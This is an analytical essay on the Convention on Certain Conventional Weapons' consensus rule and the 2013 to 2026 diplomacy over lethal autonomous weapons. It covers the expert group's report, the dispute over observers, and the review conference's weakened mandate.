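About fifty states objected, many of them parties to the Oslo treaty, and the draft failed. They argued that a new protocol allowing weapons that another treaty had just banned would make those weapons respectable again. Consensus usually protects the states with the most advanced weapons, but here it protected the supporters of a ban. In 1996 the supporters of a mine ban had accepted a weak protocol because the alternative was the still weaker one of 1980, but by 2011 the Oslo treaty had already given the draft's opponents the rule they wanted, at least for themselves.

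Whether they were right to block it depends on whether a weak rule does more to restrain armies or to legitimize the weapon. Their decision left states outside the Oslo treaty with no specific limit on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined the treaty, have both used these weapons since 2022.

### Benefits and costs

The strongest argument for consensus is that it encourages states to take part. Ebo and Prizeman write that it has brought a wide range of states into the CCW, including the main military powers and governments sceptical of any new rules on autonomous weapons. Jean Pictet argued for modest rules in 1976 in the same hope of general support. Protocol V and the amended mines protocol support this argument, because the states that insisted on weaker texts eventually accepted them.

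The Convention itself is a less encouraging example, since the United States helped to narrow the text and then took fifteen years to ratify it. A government can win concessions in exchange for its consent and still stay out, leaving the states that do join with rules it weakened.

In *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Human Rights Watch objects that a single country can block a proposal, and blames a few countries for the lack of progress on incendiary weapons at that year's review conference. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a Hamburg policy brief from the same period, recommends that the CCW change how it makes decisions and warns that another failure would damage its legitimacy. However, the number of open objectors may understate the opposition. Ebo and Prizeman observe that governments in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus,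 can hide behind the one delegation that speaks up.

An outvoted government could still refuse to join the protocol, as it can with the Ottawa and Oslo treaties, so voting would also be less coercive than its opponents sometimes imply. But that government could no longer block a ban that might stigmatize its weapons, and some governments might leave the talks.

Other forums suggest that states can have the option to vote and seldom use it. The parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons may decide by a two-thirds majority, but they took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. In 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a blocked CCW protocol could try the same, but the result would be a separate treaty, because Article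 8 leaves the adoption of protocols to a conference held under the Convention.

The consensus rule is hardest to defend when it is applied to procedure, as in a dispute over observers that had nothing to do with any state's weapons or security. At the annual meeting of November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including UN agencies, the ICRC and campaign groups, and argued that they should speak only in informal sessions (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). A year later, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the parties held the whole meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Both accounts come from a campaign group that was itself among the observers.

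Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states consider requiring consensus only for decisions of substance, or only for those that governments must carry out at home. Either change would be consistent with the main argument for the rule, that no state should have to accept limits on its own defence against its will. But under the parties' present practice, adopting either change would itself require consensus, so Russia could block it.

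## How the Convention became the forum for autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons became a diplomatic issue within about a year of Human Rights Watch's call for a pre-emptive ban in November 2012. In April 2013 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, began lobbying for a ban. The following month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. That November France, chairing the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, proposed that they take up the subject, and nobody objected.

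The CCW suited both sides. Supporters of a ban could point to its procedure for adding protocols and to its blinding laser protocol, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it. Governments that doubted the need for new rules could agree to talk because, under consensus, the talks could not produce a protocol without their consent. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were all parties, so the discussion would include the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

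### From "discuss" to "formulate"

The first mandate was only for informal talks, which the parties had their chairperson organize "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met on these terms in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created a formal GGE to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The group was due to start work in August 2017, but the parties had not paid enough of their dues to fund the session, so it first met that November.

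In 2018 the experts agreed on ten guiding principles, and in 2019 they added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain accountable for using them. They also caution against hampering peaceful uses of the technology. They contain no new prohibition, which helps explain why every government could accept them.

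By 2021 many governments wanted to negotiate a treaty, but India, Russia and the United States were among those opposed. The GGE could not agree on recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference that December. The conference extended the group's work with a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the annual meeting strengthened the mandate, telling the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (restated in United Nations, 2025). The instrument could therefore be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

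The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, drafted a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the Convention's 128 parties among them, a narrow majority.

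Adopting the text required consensus, however, which encouraged delegates to delete whatever anyone disliked. Belgium warned in March 2026 against a "consensus spree", the peace group WILPF reported. According to Al-Monitor (2026), In den Bosch acknowledged the same month that states would miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

### The report of 4 September 2026

On the afternoon of the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that objections from the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus that night, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

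The report gave the parties an agreed description of the weapons, which they had been unable to reach since 2013. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarizes the description. A lethal autonomous weapon system combines a weapon with technical components and can identify, select and attack targets, with potentially fatal results, without an operator intervening. The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike.

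To comply with humanitarian law, states should operate such systems under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility cannot pass to the machine. They should limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and where feasible keep the ability to stop the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust the machine too readily.

Governments disagreed about how significant this was. France told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report contained "clear prohibitions". The ICRC found that the group had merely confirmed general principles and had failed to agree on the content of any specific ban or restriction. The ICRC's reading seems more accurate, because In den Bosch himself described the prohibitions as an affirmation of existing law. The report omitted two proposed bans, one on autonomous weapons that target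 people and the other on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC noted that the second had broad support.

Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Magnus Løvold identifies them as the United States and Russia. He covers the talks for Spoiler Alert, a newsletter from Lex International, an organisation that supports a treaty. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), he writes that the two countries' representatives deleted or diluted provisions that most other states wanted.

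### The arguments over binding rules

Governments explained their positions at the preparatory meeting. The quotations here come from the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is not an official record.

Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use artificial intelligence and said it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. It said the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions".

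India warned against stigmatizing new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and noted that states "inhabit different security realities". It wanted the group to keep deliberating and not rush to write rules. China was less explicit, supporting the continued development of rules within the Convention and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when a state should review a weapon it has modified. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes, it favoured a non-binding document that governments could revise as technology and military practice changed, and could apply without waiting for ratifications. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

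Austria replied to such arguments that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The main weakness in Russia's position is that letting each government decide the form of human control would produce just that variety. The American position is harder to dismiss because, although Washington concedes that the application of existing law needs more explanation, a voluntary document could provide it.

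The voluntary document, which would not be binding, would probably come into use before a protocol, but perhaps by only two years. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for it than it seems. The United States proposed to finish a first version by the end of 2029, a year after the date by which Peru wanted a draft protocol. A protocol would still need 20 ratifications, and the one on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force.

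*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites Stop Killer Robots as saying that 130 countries worldwide supported a binding instrument and only about a dozen opposed one. Halfway through the review conference in November, the campaign published a separate count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which included states open to a binding protocol as well as committed supporters. If all 98 were parties to the Convention, they made up three-quarters of its membership.

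Their positions differed. Switzerland sought a binding instrument but would accept one that mixed legal and political commitments. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate and warned against taking the subject out of the CCW. Panama said the group should meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions.

### Rival mandates

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious proposal, which allowed one year to negotiate a protocol. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, circulated a draft that allowed two years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the draft's terms.

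| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | A draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the annual meeting of 2028 | 10 a year |

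The larger European powers had taken a position between these camps in September. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, but recognized that others disagreed and offered to work on a compromise. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus behind it, and did not mention negotiation. Germany had joined Belgium, France and Singapore in a working paper that, according to Panama, raised the possibility of using Article 8.

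On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China was among the 9 that abstained. The majority was this large partly because a government could vote for "an instrument" without committing itself to a treaty.

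### The dispute over observers

Russia had been trying since 2023 to restrict when observers could speak, and because of the dispute, the parties had to hold their 2024 meeting informally. In 2025 they skipped the general debate and finished their annual meeting in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme.

Two more meetings stalled in the week before the review conference, when the parties to Protocol V and to the amended mines protocol failed to adopt agendas at their annual conferences on 12 and 13 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, sets out Russia's conditions. Observers could speak only in one segment at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

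Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that they would let one delegation overrule the president of the meeting. The United States, which shared Russia's opposition to a treaty, also objected to the conditions.

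The review conference opened on Monday 16 November with the dispute unresolved. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to carry out the conference's purpose, a formal review of the Convention and its protocols, and could not agree on the opening part of their final declaration.

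Delegates could still take decisions, presumably because the consensus rule rests on practice and does not depend on written rules. They negotiated in closed meetings and amended the final document orally before adopting it. The document records both the lack of an agenda and a new mandate on autonomous weapons.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold (2026) reconstructs the closed talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His sympathies are plain, and some details come from hallway conversation, but he gives the successive wordings and approximate times.

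A clear majority supported Peru's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Some delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A new sentence suggested that the text would mostly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

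On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared that called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone knew what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Over the following hours, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions. The "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without that presumption.

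At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer provided for a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and the conference could agree.

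Press reports differ on who was responsible. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reprints part of a Swiss report that singles out the United States among the opponents. Løvold's headline names both countries, but every specific objection he reports from the last night came from Russia. The United States had already argued openly against a binding text and did not need to object again while Russia was objecting.

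### What the new mandate leaves open

The change of verb matters because the CCW parties had a protocol on explosive remnants of war within a year of authorizing experts to negotiate, whereas the 2021 mandate to "elaborate" measures on autonomous weapons produced no rules. The stated goal has nevertheless moved forward, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument. The conference also formally endorsed the elements agreed in September. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

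According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted text on UNODA's website, the group's experts are to specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Their report will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

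The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. It will meet for another ten days in 2028 before it reports. Because the experts must adopt the report by consensus, any party can block a recommendation for a protocol. The next review conference is in 2031.

Supporters of a treaty have two ways around this. In September, Panama suggested exploring the first, a conference under Article 8. Calling one takes 65 parties, and 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate. But some of them may be reluctant to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and the parties have never settled whether such a conference could adopt a protocol by vote.

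The other option is to take the talks outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the review conference failed to agree. Just before the conference, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a parallel process.

Russia calls any other forum counterproductive, and South Korea fears that competing efforts would undermine one another. The strongest objection is that, as the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 points out, a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A treaty made outside the CCW would have the same gap. Its supporters would have to rely on stigma to influence the countries that stayed out, but they could at least include the two bans that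 the experts left out in September.
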